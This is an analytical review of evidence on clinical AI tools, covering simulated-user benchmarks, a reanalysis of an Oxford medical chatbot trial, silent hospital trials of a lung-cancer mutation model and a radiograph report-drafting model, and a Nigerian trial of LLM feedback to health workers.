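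Simulated users can be improved, but checking them is still difficult. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark for simulated users, reports that they were too wordy and polite but became more reliable when given profiles of real users' styles and knowledge. For *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers made a simulated user give one AI agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, yet none of the four existing sets of checks they tried detected it. A developer of a health chatbot would therefore need results from real patients to know whether a simulated patient was reliable.

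### Splitting the fall from 95% to 34%

Raman and colleagues reanalysed the trial to estimate how much of the fall in naming conditions came from the conversation and how much from what people did afterwards. They started with the models' score on the full scenarios and changed one feature at a time:

| Who writes the message and who decides | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the full case, the model answers | 95% | – |
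| Participants write, in a single turn, the model answers | 83% | −12 points |
| Participants write, over several turns, the model answers | 64% | −19 points |
| Participants write over several turns and give the final answer | 34% | −30 points |

Raman and colleagues attribute the first two changes, which total 31 points, to assumptions about the conversation (task assumptions) and the other 30 points to assumptions about what people do with the answer (outcome assumptions).

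The 19-point drop is surprising, because a longer conversation gives people a chance to add facts. People in a live chat often ask narrow questions, which may explain the drop. Several participants asked mainly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and these do little to prompt a model to list other conditions.

The size of each drop depends on the order of the steps. Raman and colleagues note this for the two task assumptions, which total 31 points in either order. But the split between task and outcome also changes if the human decision comes before both task assumptions.

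Suppose that people pass on a fixed share of the correct conditions that a model gives them. In the table, that share is 34 ÷ 64, or 53%. Now imagine that the model first receives the doctors' full case, and that a person reads its reply and gives the final answer:

- accuracy after the human decision: 95% × 0.53 = about 50%, a drop of 45 points
- accuracy after also switching to participants' own conversations: 34%, a further drop of 16 points

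The total is still 61 points, but the human decision now accounts for almost three-quarters of it instead of half. Neither order is more correct, because the losses multiply and there is no single way to divide them. The assumption of a fixed share is also a guess, since people might accept a correct diagnosis more readily when the chatbot has all the facts.

The figures also depend on how researchers count. Raman and colleagues' 64% is a little below the 66% to 73% that Bean and colleagues report for relevant conditions mentioned in conversations. If the average of Bean and colleagues' three figures, 69%, were used instead, the split would be 26 percentage points for the conversation and 35 for the decision.

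Raman and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration from one trial and warn that they may not apply elsewhere. They also state that better benchmarks can close around half the gap. A benchmark with patients' own messages and several turns would do this by lowering these models' score from 95% to 64%, closer to what happens in use, without improving results for the people using the chatbot.

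The split applies only to naming conditions. For the level of care, the models' own errors lowered accuracy by 44 points, and people using the models scored about 12 points lower than the models alone.

### Invented illnesses and small payments

Ethan Goh, who led the earlier trial of GPT-4 with doctors, objects in The Star's article that people may talk to a chatbot differently about an invented illness than about their own. Participants did not feel the pain or fear that a real illness can cause, and if a chatbot asked something the scenario didn't cover, they could not check their own body for the answer.

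In other ways, the task was easier than real life. Participants had a complete written description of their symptoms in plain words and could reread it while typing. A real patient has to notice the symptoms and find words for them.

People also leave out facts when they ask chatbots about their own health. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) found this in *What's Up, Doc?*, a study of about 11,000 real health conversations containing some 25,000 user messages. They also found leading questions, which can push a model into agreeing with the user. They analysed only the conversations, so their work can't show whether people make better decisions when the illness is real.

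The researchers paid each participant £2.25, which may not have been enough to motivate much effort. Low effort would have reduced scores in all four groups, so it is a better objection to the 34% figure than to the comparison with the control group. But it may not have affected the groups equally, because a hurried person in the control group could rely on what they already knew about common illnesses, whereas a hurried chatbot user might type one line and copy the first suggestion. Dropouts are less of a concern because the 101 people who went beyond the opening survey but did not finish the study were spread fairly evenly, with 20 to 30 from each group.

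### What the scoring rewards

Because one correct condition is enough, the scoring favours long lists. The question asked for all relevant conditions, and the models may have followed this more literally than participants, who listed 1.33 on average. The fall from 95% to 34% therefore probably overstates how much useful knowledge people lost. The control group's advantage is better evidence, because people in all the groups answered the same question in the same circumstances.

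A computer program compared participants' answers with the key and accepted small differences in spelling. This method could have penalised people who used everyday words, such as "brain bleed". But when the researchers scored 200 answers by hand, the program's scores differed from theirs on only four, so this is unlikely to have mattered much.

The score for the level of care counts all mistakes equally. For the brain haemorrhage, the doctors' answer was an ambulance, so choosing to travel to the emergency department was marked wrong, as was choosing to stay at home. The 43% therefore understates how many people would have reached adequate care. This scoring doesn't explain why chatbots failed to help, since it also applied to the control group.

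The trial also covered only ten illnesses, most of them common. Bean and colleagues say results might differ for rare diseases or unusual symptoms, which people are less likely to recognise unaided. A chatbot could be more useful than a search engine in such cases, but the trial did not test this.

### Newer models

All three models are now out of date. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had retired the version in the trial, that its newer models were significantly better at health questions, and that current ChatGPT models were roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. These are the company's own claims, but asking more follow-up questions would address a real weakness. Bean had said that chatbots should question users as doctors do.

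Payne replies that studies of newer models in triage suggest that the same problems remain. However, triage tests such as Mount Sinai's had no human users, so they can show that newer models still make mistakes, but not whether people still fail to use the models' correct answers. A test of 21 models that Mass General Brigham describes, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026 (HealthDay, 2026), also had no human users. The models had become better at diagnosis when they had comprehensive information, but were still weak at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing.

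In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google studied a newer model with people who asked about their own health. They tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask for missing details before settling on an answer. In their main study, 130 people talked with the tuned and ordinary versions for at least three minutes each, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants rated the tuned version as more helpful and better suited to their situation. In earlier interviews, people said they valued being asked such questions even when this delayed the answer.

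This makes it less likely that users would refuse to answer a chatbot's questions, but it doesn't show that they would choose better care. Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction, and the GPT-4o users in Oxford were willing to recommend LLMs even though they had done no better than the control group. Screen layout may also explain part of the preference, because the tuned version, unlike the other, showed its best answer so far in a separate column.

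Other studies with users leave the same gap. In a competition described by Penn State, 34 staff and students wrote health questions for chatbots, and researchers judged about 76% of the answers accurate. They did not assess what people did with the answers. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published research, found ten studies on assessing symptoms and managing one's own care. These relied mostly on what people said about their views and use of chatbots. No published trial seems to have repeated the Oxford design with current models.

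The Oxford figures allow a rough estimate of what follow-up questions alone could achieve. Suppose a newer chatbot asked good enough questions to mention a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, as the older models did when given the full case. If people still passed on only about half of the correct suggestions, they would name a relevant condition in about 47% to 50% of cases, close to the control group's result without a chatbot. To do clearly better, a chatbot would also have to make its best suggestion easier to recognise, for instance by giving one clear recommendation and the reason for it. It would take another trial with real users to find out whether people would follow that recommendation and whether it would be right often enough to justify doing so.

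## Pathology and radiology models tested in hospital workflow

Image models take their input from a scanner, so they avoid one problem in the Oxford trial, that a patient may leave out an important symptom. But a hospital still needs to know whether a model works on its own scanners and whether specialists do better work with it. Fang and Tian (2026), in *Medical Imaging Foundation Models*, a review from China, conclude that most studies still use benchmark datasets, past patients' records or controlled conditions. Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, warn that impressive results from models that combine images and text come mostly from retrospective, often small studies, and may get worse in prospective or multicentre trials.

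Fang and Tian recommend giving these models limited tasks that a specialist can check, such as triage or report drafting, according to TranSpread's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026). Two US teams have tried models on such tasks with live cases, one using lung tumour slides and the other using plain X-rays.

### Predicting a lung cancer mutation from a slide

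A mutation in the EGFR gene drives some lung adenocarcinomas, the most common type of lung cancer. Patients with such a mutation do better if their first treatment is a drug that targets EGFR, so doctors usually wait for a genetic result before starting treatment. Full sequencing takes two to three weeks. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, therefore also runs a rapid genetic test, which takes about two days but misses some of the less common mutations. The rapid test also uses up tissue from tiny biopsies, and up to a quarter of cases end up with too little for sequencing.

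*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes EAGLE, which predicts the mutation from the stained slide that pathologists already use for diagnosis. EAGLE is based on Prov-GigaPath, a public pathology foundation model that turns each small patch of a slide into a list of 1,536 numbers. A second component assigns a weight to each patch and combines the lists, and a third calculates the probability of a mutation. The team trained all three together on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, using sequencing results as the correct answers.

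On another 1,742 slides from the same centre, the AUROC was 0.847. It was 0.90 for tumours in the lung itself but only 0.75 for metastases (tumours that had spread elsewhere), so the team proposed using EAGLE only for the former. Results from other sources varied:

| Source of slides | Slides | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, New York | 294 | 0.870 |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection | 519 | 0.860 |
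| Technical University of Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
| Sahlgrenska University Hospital, Gothenburg | 95 | 0.772 |

The paper's main figure for outside data is 0.870 on 1,484 slides, slightly better than on its internal data. But that total includes repeat scans of the Mount Sinai slides on two other scanners, so one hospital supplies more than half of the total. The unweighted average of the four rows is 0.83. The Gothenburg slides came from tumours surgically removed from the lung, so the fair comparison for their result is the 0.90 for lung tumours in New York. The size of that drop is uncertain because there were only 95 Gothenburg slides.

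### Rapid tests saved and mutations missed

From May to August 2024, Campanella and colleagues ran EAGLE silently on live cases at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Every hour, a program checked for newly scanned slides and matched them with orders for genetic tests. EAGLE's result was ready a median of 44 minutes after the laboratory registered the order, compared with 49 hours for the rapid test and 18 days for sequencing. The AUROC on 197 lung tumours was 0.890, so EAGLE remained accurate on slides made after the team finished the model.

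The team's proposed workflow uses two cut-offs. Patients who score below the lower one count as negative and those who score above the upper one count as positive, both without a rapid test. Everyone in between has the test as usual. Before the trial, the team chose three pairs of cut-offs using data from earlier patients.

The paper reports the results as percentages. For the loosest pair, they translate into patients roughly as follows:

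- rapid tests avoided: 43.1% of 197 = 85
- positive results: 61, of which 98.4% were right, so 60 right and 1 wrong
- negative results: 136, of which 96.3% were right, so 131 right and 5 missed mutations

About 65 of the 197 patients therefore had a mutation. The same method gives the other two rows:

| Lower and upper cut-off | Rapid tests avoided | Missed mutations | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
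| 0.004 and 0.999 | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.023 and 0.997 | 73 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.038 and 0.995 | 85 | 5 | 1 |

The rapid test alone also misses some mutations. Among 1,685 patients who had both the rapid test and sequencing at the centre between January 2022 and July 2024, the rapid test detected 91.8% of the mutations that sequencing found, so it would be expected to miss about 5 of 65. EAGLE could therefore have avoided up to 85 tests with no obvious increase in errors. The middle pair looks like the best trade-off, since the loosest pair avoids only 12 more tests and misses one more mutation, although a difference of one patient could easily be due to chance.

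The trial is too small to support Campanella and colleagues' claim that the results demonstrate noninferiority, meaning that the new workflow is no worse than the old one. For the loosest pair, the 95% confidence interval for the share of negative results that were correct runs from 93.0% to 99.2%, which corresponds to about 1 to 10 missed mutations.

If EAGLE misses a mutation, a patient may start the wrong treatment before sequencing corrects the mistake. A false positive is less dangerous because the team would require sequencing before giving anyone a targeted drug. Sequencing is needed because EAGLE can't identify which EGFR mutation a patient has, and different mutations need different drugs. The table doesn't show the delay this can cause. A patient with a very high score who skips the rapid test may wait 18 days for sequencing, when the rapid test could have identified a common mutation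 in two.

It is also unclear how much EAGLE would help patients whose biopsies are too small to sequence. These patients have the most to gain from a test that uses up no tissue, but the researchers could not check EAGLE's predictions for them without sequencing results. EAGLE tended to be less accurate on slides with less tissue.

### Why accuracy can fall between hospitals

Laboratories prepare and stain tissue differently, so the same kind of tumour can look paler or pinker in one hospital than in another. Scanners also differ in sharpness, contrast and image compression. A model may learn these differences along with the signs of disease.

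Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024), in *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*, measured how much grading performance can drop when a model is tested on slides from a different hospital. They used 10,616 prostate biopsies from Radboud in the Netherlands and Karolinska in Sweden, and trained small grading models on image features from 11 pathology foundation models. They measured agreement with the recorded grade on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With features from UNI, one of the foundation models, agreement was 0.888 when the training and test slides came from both hospitals. It fell to 0.247 when the grading model was trained on Radboud slides and tested on Karolinska slides. Agreement also fell sharply with the other foundation models.

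The hospitals also had different proportions of mild and severe cancers, so the researchers repeated the test with equal numbers of each grade. The drop was only slightly smaller, which suggests that the images' appearance was the main cause, though pathologists at the two hospitals may also have graded differently. Training on more Radboud slides did not improve results at Karolinska, but adding some Karolinska slides brought accuracy close to that of training on Karolinska slides alone.

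This test was harsh because the grading models were trained on data from a single hospital and the foundation models were kept frozen. EAGLE's performance fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.77 in Gothenburg.

Individual patients' scores can also change between scanners when the AUROC is stable, which can be a problem for any tool that relies on cut-offs. The Mount Sinai slides gave similar AUROCs on all three scanners (0.870 to 0.884), but scores from the Philips scanner correlated at only about 0.83 with those from each of the other two, which correlated at 0.94 with each other. Campanella and colleagues took these correlations as evidence of robustness, but a correlation of 0.83 still allows some patients' scores to shift considerably. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study in which scanning the same slides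 on different scanners changed models' calibration but barely changed the AUROC.

If a new scanner halved every EAGLE score, the patients would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change. But a patient with a mutation and a score of 0.06, who would have had a rapid test under the loosest cut-offs, would now score 0.03 and count as negative. A hospital with different scanners would therefore need to check the cut-offs as well as the AUROC.

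In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues at the Korean medical AI company Lunit tested this on the same task. They scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners and used five foundation models to predict EGFR mutations. With every model, the output for a specimen depended on the scanner. The variation was largest for Prov-GigaPath, the model on which EAGLE is based. However, Carloni and colleagues used it unmodified, whereas Campanella's team had retrained it.

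The reliability of a negative result also depends on how common mutations are among the patients tested. In the New York trial, 5 of 136 negative results (4%) were wrong under the loosest cut-offs. If half of 200 patients at another hospital had a mutation, the same error rates would produce about 8 missed mutations among 107 negative results (7%).

Developers can reduce the effect of scanners. Carloni and colleagues added a training step that makes a model produce more similar features for the same specimen scanned on different machines. This reduced the variation by between 8%, for Prov-GigaPath, and 69%, and all five models predicted the mutation slightly more accurately. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that further training raised ten models' average score on PathoROB, a benchmark of robustness to laboratory and scanner differences, from 0.72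 to 0.87. But a higher score may not mean better performance at a particular hospital. One model that Gustafsson and Rantalainen tested had been designed for robustness, yet at Karolinska it was not clearly better than the larger model it was derived from.

### Drafting radiograph reports

Radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital network based in Chicago, used a model's drafts in real reports, whereas EAGLE's output stayed hidden. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes the model. It takes a new radiograph, the most recent earlier one of the same body part and the reason for the examination, and writes a full report, usually within about three seconds. The team trained it on 4.2 million of the network's own radiograph studies, covering the whole body.

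Radiologists could load the draft into their usual reporting software and edit it as they would a trainee's report. They had to confirm that they had interpreted the images themselves. The number of word edits was typically 31% of the draft's length for chest radiographs and 63% for other body parts.

Between November 2023 and April 2024, 22 radiologists used the model's drafts to report 11,980 radiographs. The researchers compared these with the same number of radiographs that the radiologists had reported before they first used the model. The average time per report fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a saving of 29.4 seconds (15.5%). The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be much smaller or larger.

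The time saved also varied widely between radiologists, and Huang and colleagues' supplement shows that seven of the 22 were slower with drafts. The reported saving of 29 seconds is close to a plain average over radiologists, in which someone who read 20 radiographs counts as much as someone who read 3,000. Averaged over radiographs, the saving was about 18 seconds. One radiologist, who read a quarter of the radiographs, accounts for about four-fifths of the total time saved, and the others saved an average of about 5 seconds per radiograph. The result stayed significant when the researchers left out any one radiologist, but their analysis concerned the typical radiologist, whereas the total hours a hospital would save depend more on the radiologists who read the most.

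### What the comparison leaves uncertain

Drafts were not assigned at random, so a general change at the hospitals, such as faster software, could have sped up everyone's work. To check for this, the researchers also examined radiologists who did not use the model. Those radiologists' average time went from 184 to 194 seconds. The change was not significant, which makes a general speed-up unlikely.

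Selection may have biased the comparison with the earlier radiographs. Radiologists chose whether to use the draft and may have used it more often when the radiograph was simple or the draft looked good, whereas the earlier radiographs were a consecutive series that included the hard ones. The two sets had similar proportions of each body part, but two chest radiographs can differ greatly in difficulty. The radiologists who started using the model early may also have been those most likely to benefit. Researchers could address the selection of radiographs by randomizing whether a draft is available for each one, as long as they analyzed every radiograph in its assigned group.

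Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a later Northwestern study of 52,230 CT scans, in which reporting efficiency rose by nearly a quarter. Radiologists could again choose whether to use the draft, so selection could still have affected the result, even with more scans.

Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the radiographs and their final reports, without knowing which half had been written with drafts, and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections or notes to 16 reports from the period without drafts and 17 from the period with them. These results are reassuring about common errors but provide little evidence about rare ones. If drafts caused one extra serious error in every 200 reports, the reviewers would have encountered only about two such errors. The reviewers also gave unanimous accuracy ratings to only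 61% of the reports.

Whether the drafts would be as useful at other hospitals is also unknown. On a measure of how well their findings matched those in radiologists' reports, the drafts scored 0.254 for chest radiographs from Northwestern but 0.163 for a public set from another hospital. Further training on that hospital's data raised the score to 0.229. The images may not explain the whole drop, because the model did not receive the reason for the examination and the other hospital's radiologists may write reports in a different style.

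### Collapsed lungs flagged in silence

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the drafts could be used to identify patients who needed urgent attention. They chose pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. A program searched each draft for a pneumothorax and used the health record to exclude patients already known or likely to have one, for example after chest surgery. The test ran silently from February to April 2024 on 97,651 radiographs.

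The program raised 78 flags, about one a day. Radiologists' reports confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them. Radiologists had alerted patients' doctors to an unexpected pneumothorax on 33 radiographs, and the program flagged 24 of these, or 72.7%. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 56% to 85%. In eight of the nine missed cases, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain.

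Despite the reported specificity of 99.9%, only 24 of the 78 flags (31%) were for cases that met the researchers' definition of an urgent pneumothorax, because almost none of the radiographs showed one. But one flag a day is a light burden, and many of the other flagged radiographs did show a pneumothorax, so staff would be less likely to ignore these flags than those from the sepsis alarm.

The program's flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the scan, whereas radiologists alerted the patient's doctors after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, a first reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the emergency department sent the patient home, then called them back six hours later. An alert might have prevented this, but nobody was shown the flags during the study, so it could not measure whether they would have sped up treatment.

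### Decisions that a silent trial cannot test

A silent trial is good at finding faults in how a model connects to the hospital's software. Six of the Northwestern flags should not have appeared, because information about the patient's location or earlier scan results reached the health record too late for the program to use. A test on completed records would probably have missed this. Researchers can also correct a fault and repeat the trial. After Kwong and colleagues fixed the problems with their kidney model, its AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of silent data.

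Hiding a model's output from staff during a silent test protects patients from its errors and keeps it from influencing the diagnosis used to judge it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, which describes a silent test in the NHS, counts the absence of automation bias (over-trust in a computer's advice) as a safety advantage. But because staff can't respond to hidden output, such a test can't measure how much automation bias the tool would cause once radiologists could see its results.

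The laboratory still ran all 85 rapid tests that EAGLE would have avoided, so the reduction is calculated, not observed. Pathologists might not trust a low score enough to skip the test. If they ordered half of those tests anyway, the reduction would fall to about 43. They might also improve on the model's results, for example by ordering a test despite a low score because the slide contains mostly blood. Campanella and colleagues suggest that such checks could lower the error rate substantially, but they did not test this.

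A successful silent trial at one hospital also doesn't show that a model will work at another. EAGLE's trial used new patients, but it took place at Memorial Sloan Kettering, which had supplied the model's training slides. The team has published the model so that other hospitals can check it and set their own cut-offs. In July 2025 the team was planning to expand to more sites in preparation for regulatory approval, according to Mount Sinai's *Study Shows How AI Could Help Pathologists Match Cancer Patients*.

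Project CANAIRI, an international group, is writing guidance on running silent trials, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants these trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Campanella and colleagues say the next step for EAGLE should be a trial in which doctors use its predictions to guide patients' care.

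## The Nigerian clinics where reviewers and examining doctors disagreed

Clinicians can try out an AI tool's advice on real patients without putting the patients at risk if a separate doctor makes the actual decisions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial at two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. The clinicians were community health workers with a three-year diploma. A nurse or doctor usually supervises such workers, but in poorly staffed public clinics they may be the main providers of care. The researchers wanted to know whether an LLM could give these workers the second opinion that a supervising doctor would.

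### Two plans for every patient

Each visit had five steps:

1. A health worker questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A prescription could depend on a test result.
2. The clinic's record software sent the note to the LLM. The health worker read the feedback and could revise the plan.
3. A physician examined the patient independently and decided on the real treatment.
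4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, unless the physician had already ordered them.
5. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician reviewed the results and rated the health worker's original and revised plans, without being told which was which.

The researchers registered the trial in advance as *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025). The registry entry lists the model as o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024. The researchers prompted it to give two or three short, practical recommendations, and included the clinic's available tests and treatment rules in the prompt. In one sample reply, about a patient with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107, the advice was to measure the pressure again and, if it was still high, treat it before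 giving naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure.

The trial covered 660 visits between 30 January and 26 May 2025. For almost four weeks, a software error made physicians always read the original plan first. Physicians tended to judge whichever plan they read first more harshly, so this error would have favoured the LLM. The researchers therefore used physicians' ratings only from the 491 visits after they fixed the error, and the main results include 450 of these. They kept all 660 visits for comparisons that did not depend on a physician's opinion.

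Health workers took the feedback seriously. They changed the prescriptions in 54% of notes, the diagnoses in 41% and the test orders in 33%.

### Four yardsticks

Abaluck and colleagues judged these changes in four ways: ratings by the examining physicians, agreement with the physicians' own plans, laboratory results, and academic doctors' later review of some of the notes. The table shows how often the original plans had a problem and how much revision changed that share. The 95% intervals are approximate, calculated from the published standard errors.

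| Yardstick | Sample | Problem | Original plans | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic reviewers | 59 selected patients | Any treatment error | 63.4% | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) |
| Examining physicians | The same 59 patients | Any treatment error | 93.2% | −3.6 (−13.0 to 5.8) |
| Examining physicians | 450 patients | Any treatment error | 64.2% | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| Agreement with physician's plan | 660 patients | Lacks a drug the physician prescribed | 65.6% | −1.4 (−3.0 to 0.2) |
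| Agreement with physician's plan | 660 patients | Lacks a diagnosis the physician made | 73.0% | −0.2 (−1.6 to 1.2) |
| Laboratory tests | 1,416 pairs of patient and condition | Wrong treatment for the condition | 7.4% | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.4) |

The physicians found errors in almost two-thirds of the original plans, so the LLM had many errors to correct. Revised plans were slightly less likely to lack a necessary drug (by 2.5 percentage points) or care instruction (2.2 points). But they included more tests that physicians thought unlikely to be useful, about 10 per 100 patients instead of 8. Physicians expected the two plans to cause equal harm in 51% of cases. In the rest, they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often than the original.

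The physicians also estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose if treated according to the health worker's plan instead of the physician's. Abaluck and colleagues' analysis plan lists the worked examples that came with the scale. For an adult, an unnecessary antibiotic for a viral cold counts as a loss of 2.5 hours, untreated uncomplicated malaria as nine weeks, and failure to give the right antibiotics for septic shock as 23 years.

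The share of plans with a severe expected loss fell from 2.9% to 2.0% after revision, or by about 4 patients in 450. The paper's text gives a slightly larger reduction of 1.1 points. The drop could be due to chance, or it could reflect a worthwhile reduction in the most dangerous errors. A trial would need many more patients to determine which.

To compare the plans with physicians' plans, two researchers grouped equivalent diagnoses and drugs, so that a syrup and a tablet of the same medicine matched. A yes-or-no measure can miss improvements, because a plan with three surplus drugs is still a mismatch after the health worker removes one. But the counts did not improve either. Before revision, the average plan had 1.68 drugs that the physician had not prescribed, and afterwards it had 1.73.

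### What the laboratory found

The laboratory results did not depend on any doctor's judgement of the plans. The researchers counted patients without relevant symptoms as negative unless a test showed otherwise. For patients whose status they could establish, the plans ordered the following tests:

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients assessed | 575 | 354 | 449 |
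| Patients with the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Of these, tested under the original plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Tested under the revised plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Tested under the physician's plan | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients without the condition, tested under the original plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Tested under the revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Tested under the physician's plan | 129 | 11 | 16 |

For urinary infection and anaemia, the revised plans led to 36 more negative tests and two more detected cases. The extra tests could still be worthwhile, since a urine test costs about 50 US cents and an untreated infection can be serious. But the LLM was poor at choosing whom to test. Only 1 of the 27 anaemia tests it added was positive (3.7%), compared with 11% among all patients assessed for anaemia.

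Revision avoided 22 negative malaria tests in the dry season, when malaria is rare, but most of the reduction came from the first four weeks. Among the 424 patients assessed for malaria after that, negative tests fell by only 1.4 percentage points, which could be chance. The model was also prompted to suggest a malaria test only if nothing else explained the fever, so some of the reduction may be due to the clinic's rules rather than the model.

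When revising a plan, one health worker also removed a positive malaria test by misapplying good advice. The LLM had said to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

### Why the academics preferred the revised plans

The academic reviewers were three doctors from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano, with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. Two of them reviewed each of the 59 patients. The researchers had selected these patients because the examining physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different. The 15.8-point fall in errors therefore can't be applied to patients in general.

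The two groups of doctors rated the same patients, so the selection doesn't explain why they disagreed. The academics picked the revised plan as less harmful more often than the original, by 25 points, while the physicians favored the original by 7 points. If the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, the gap of about 33 points has a margin of error of about 27, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap in errors found (15.8 against 3.6 points) is less certain. The groups saw similar reductions in the risk of long-term harm, of 8.4 and 6.5 points, though only the academics' was statistically significant.

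When Abaluck and colleagues read the cases, the disagreement seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM often prompted health workers to act on it, and the academics gave this more credit than the physicians did. The LLM's instructions were to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient showed signs of severe heart trouble.

Either group could be right. The academics had more training and may have had a better sense of the long-term risk of stroke. The physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that someone who came in with a sore leg would take blood pressure tablets indefinitely. The trial did not follow the patients for the years it would take to find out which group was right.

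According to a preprint version of the abstract, the results highlight "a gap between chart-based reviews and real-world clinical relevance". The World Bank's version fits the evidence more closely, saying that the academics' review of a selected sample suggested better management of long-term risks. GPT-5, which also had no contact with the patients, rated the harm from the plans of up to 450 of them, and its ratings showed no significant improvement. Lack of contact with patients is therefore not enough to explain the academics' preference.

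### What a written note can hide

Judging care from notes still warrants caution. Abaluck and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies of LLM support in working clinics, and both relied on record review. One was an audit of errors in Kenyan primary care.

A health worker might see a woman with a fever and order a malaria test without asking whether it hurts to urinate. The note would look consistent to a reviewer because the plan fits the recorded symptoms, but a physician who asked the question might find a urinary infection. If an LLM prompted the health worker to add advice on fluids and warning signs, the note would look more thorough but still miss the infection.

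Miller, Amouzou and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Quality of Sick Child Care Provided by Community Health Workers*, measured this problem in Ethiopia. Observers watched health workers treat sick children, and a second professional then re-examined each child. The re-examinations showed that 27 of 37 children with pneumonia had received the right treatment. A review of the health workers' registers detected only 1 of the 10 failures. Yet the overall rate of correct treatment was similar, at 79% in the registers and 73% in the re-examinations. A record review can therefore give a plausible overall rate while misjudging most of the children who received the wrong care.

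Doctors' records have the same weakness. UCSF (2004) reports a study in which medical records were wrong 43% of the time about whether doctors had made the right diagnosis. The usual gold standard is a trained actor who visits the doctor unannounced, pretends to be ill, and records what the doctor did. In developing countries, record reviews have correlated poorly with these actors' reports, according to *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*.

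Good writing can also hide errors in what a note does contain. In *TN-Eval* (Shah, Xu and colleagues, 2025), therapists assessed notes that therapists and two LLMs had written about 50 therapy conversations. They rated the LLMs' notes as more accurate overall, at 4.68 and 4.90 out of 5, compared with 4.43 for the human notes. But when they checked each sentence against the transcript, the human notes scored higher, at 87.0 out of 100, compared with 68.5 and 71.8 for the LLMs' notes.

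An LLM can also improve a note without changing what the clinician would do. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), a study of AI advice in eye care, points out that busy clinicians often write down only the next step. When they see a fuller plan, they may add things they already intended to do. Some of the changes in Kano may have been additions like these, since health workers said the LLM had improved their documentation in 95% of visits.

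These weaknesses probably explain only part of the academics' preference. The academics had the physician's note and all the test results as well as the health workers' notes, so they could spot a fact the health worker had missed if the physician had written it down. They couldn't know what the physician had noticed but not recorded.

The LLM had less information than the physician because it saw only the health worker's note. To test how much this mattered, the researchers replaced the health worker's account of symptoms and findings with the physician's, kept the health worker's diagnosis and plan, and ran the model again. Its recommendations on laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's decisions, but those on prescriptions barely changed. Across all types of recommendation, it made 1.25 per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's, compared with 1.32 before.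 Missing information therefore explained little of the disagreement, unless the physicians' notes were also incomplete.

### Whether health workers could tell good advice from bad

Supporters of clinical AI often rely on clinicians to catch its mistakes. To test whether they do, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each of the LLM's recommendations would move the plan closer to the physician's or further from it, and whether the health worker had followed the recommendation.

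The LLM suggested an average of 3.75 changes per patient, and health workers followed 34% of them. Of all the suggestions, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those that health workers followed. Health workers therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

The published averages also allow a comparison by type of advice. The table shows what share of the recommendations health workers followed:

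| Type of recommendation | Followed, if it moved the plan closer | Followed, if it moved the plan away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Symptoms and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

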